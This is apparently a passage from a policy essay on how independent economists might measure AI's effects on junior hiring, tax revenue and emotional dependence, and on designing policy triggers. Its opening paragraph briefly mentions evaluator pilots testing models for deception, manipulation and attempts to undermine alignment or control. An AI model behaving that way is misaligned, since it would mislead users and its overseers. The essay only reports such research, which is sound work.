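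The scopes the evaluators have described do not cover jobs, loneliness or how courts work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent checking how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. METR's study of research speed comes closest to the Anthropic Institute's agenda, because AI-driven research is one of the agenda's four areas. Transluce's work also bears on users, since a model that manipulates its testers may manipulate a customer, but it does not involve following customers for a year.

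The arrangement could still be a good model for economists, because Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI had placed on its work. An economist with the same right could report that OpenAI had refused a request for data on business customers. This right would have been useful in 2025, when the public had only anonymous accounts of what OpenAI's economists could publish.

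### A trigger for junior hiring

If an independent economist found that AI had reduced junior hiring, a threshold like those for biological weapons would be hard to use in response. Those thresholds apply to one developer, usually before release, while a fall in hiring shows up much later and may come from a dozen models.

Anthropic proposes a framework that uses the American unemployment rate as the "primary trigger" for government action, with different policies at about 5%, at about 10%, and above historical peaks. At about 10%, for example, the government would expand unemployment insurance. The unemployment rate is a sensible trigger for income support because people understand it and statisticians publish it regularly.

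The national unemployment rate is a poor way to notice what has happened so far, because the young workers affected are a small part of the labour force. Suppose the labour force has 170 million people, 12 million of them in their early twenties. If unemployment among those 12 million doubled from 8% to 16%, another 960,000 people would be out of work. The national rate would rise by less than 0.6 points, from the 4.3% that ABC News reported in June to about 4.9%, just short of the lowest trigger. Anthropic says that governments should also watch wages, underemployment and other signals, but it doesn't set levels for them.

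A narrower trigger might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Choice | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of newly hired 22- to 25-year-olds who enter the jobs most exposed to AI, normally 40% | The share also falls if young people prefer other jobs or if other industries boom |
| Level | Below 35% | Ordinary swings can cross the line |
| Actor | The national labour department | It needs money and legal authority in advance |
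| Action | Pay half the first year's wages of each new trainee in those jobs | Firms collect the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway |

The level is hard to set because the share varies from quarter to quarter. If ordinary quarterly swings have a standard deviation of 3 points, a normal quarter has about a 5% chance of falling below 35% by luck. Over ten years, or 40 independent quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 86%. Requiring two low quarters in a row cuts that to about 8%. But if the share has really fallen to 35%, each quarter has only a 50% chance of falling below the line, so the stricter rule has a 25% chance of raising an alarm in the first six months.

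Since 1970, the US Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. According to Anthropic's framework, the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Researchers are working on alternatives. A joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will connect signs of disruption to policies prepared in advance. The Progressive Policy Institute is using an OpenAI grant to design "livelihood insurance" that pays out after broad changes in an occupation.

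Unlike a wage subsidy, a rule that delayed the next model would require someone to prove that AI caused the fall. Suppose a developer releases a model in January. Firms take a year to change their hiring, the labour department waits for two low quarters, and the figures take three months to appear, so the trigger fires 21 months after the release. By then many firms have switched to newer models from several companies, and some are running a free one on their own computers, so it would be unclear which company's next model the regulator should delay. Anthropic supports rules on how fast firms displace workers if unemployment nears 10%, but says they have to apply to every firm.

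With emotional dependence, it is clearer who would act on a trigger. A developer that tested a new version of its chatbot on a random share of users could withdraw it if the number showing signs of serious dependence passed a set level. But the company would have a conflict of interest, because it would measure the harm, choose the level and lose revenue if it acted. An outside evaluator could publish the level before the trial began and hold the results.

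### Findings that need no threshold

Many findings are useful even when no threshold for action has been set, such as findings about how AI affects tax revenue. According to Anthropic's framework, effective tax rates on labour are well above those on capital. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60 and pay 30% in tax, while owners receive $40 and pay 15%. The government collects $24. If AI shifts $10 from workers to owners, the government collects $22.50, or about 6% less, although the economy is the same size. A finance ministry that knew about this shift could adjust its rates a little each year. The Tax Foundation is using its OpenAI grant to study how AI could change the balance between tax revenue from labour and from capital.

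Some policies would be less effective if governments waited for a trigger before starting them. Anthropic wants to give Americans investment accounts that grow with the economy, and says they must start before disruption is visible. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in twenty years but only $1,280 in five. If a government waited for 10% unemployment before opening the accounts, they would hold very little when people needed the money.

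Research on training can also be useful straight away. The framework reports mixed evidence on traditional government retraining, but significant income gains from shorter programmes tied to particular employers. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse one, had promising results in an American study but weaker ones in Canada and Germany. A labour ministry choosing between these programmes needs to know which one works, and it can choose without knowing how many jobs AI has destroyed. Anthropic's fund is considering a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected programmes for job seekers to see whether they still worked at that size.

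Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that voluntary changes by companies can't replace a government response that holds every company to the same standard. For example, after the Turkish maths experiment, a developer could have made its chatbot give pupils hints instead of answers, without first agreeing on how many lost exam marks were too many. But pupils who wanted answers might have switched to a competitor's chatbot. A school that buys the software for its lessons can require the hints in its contract.
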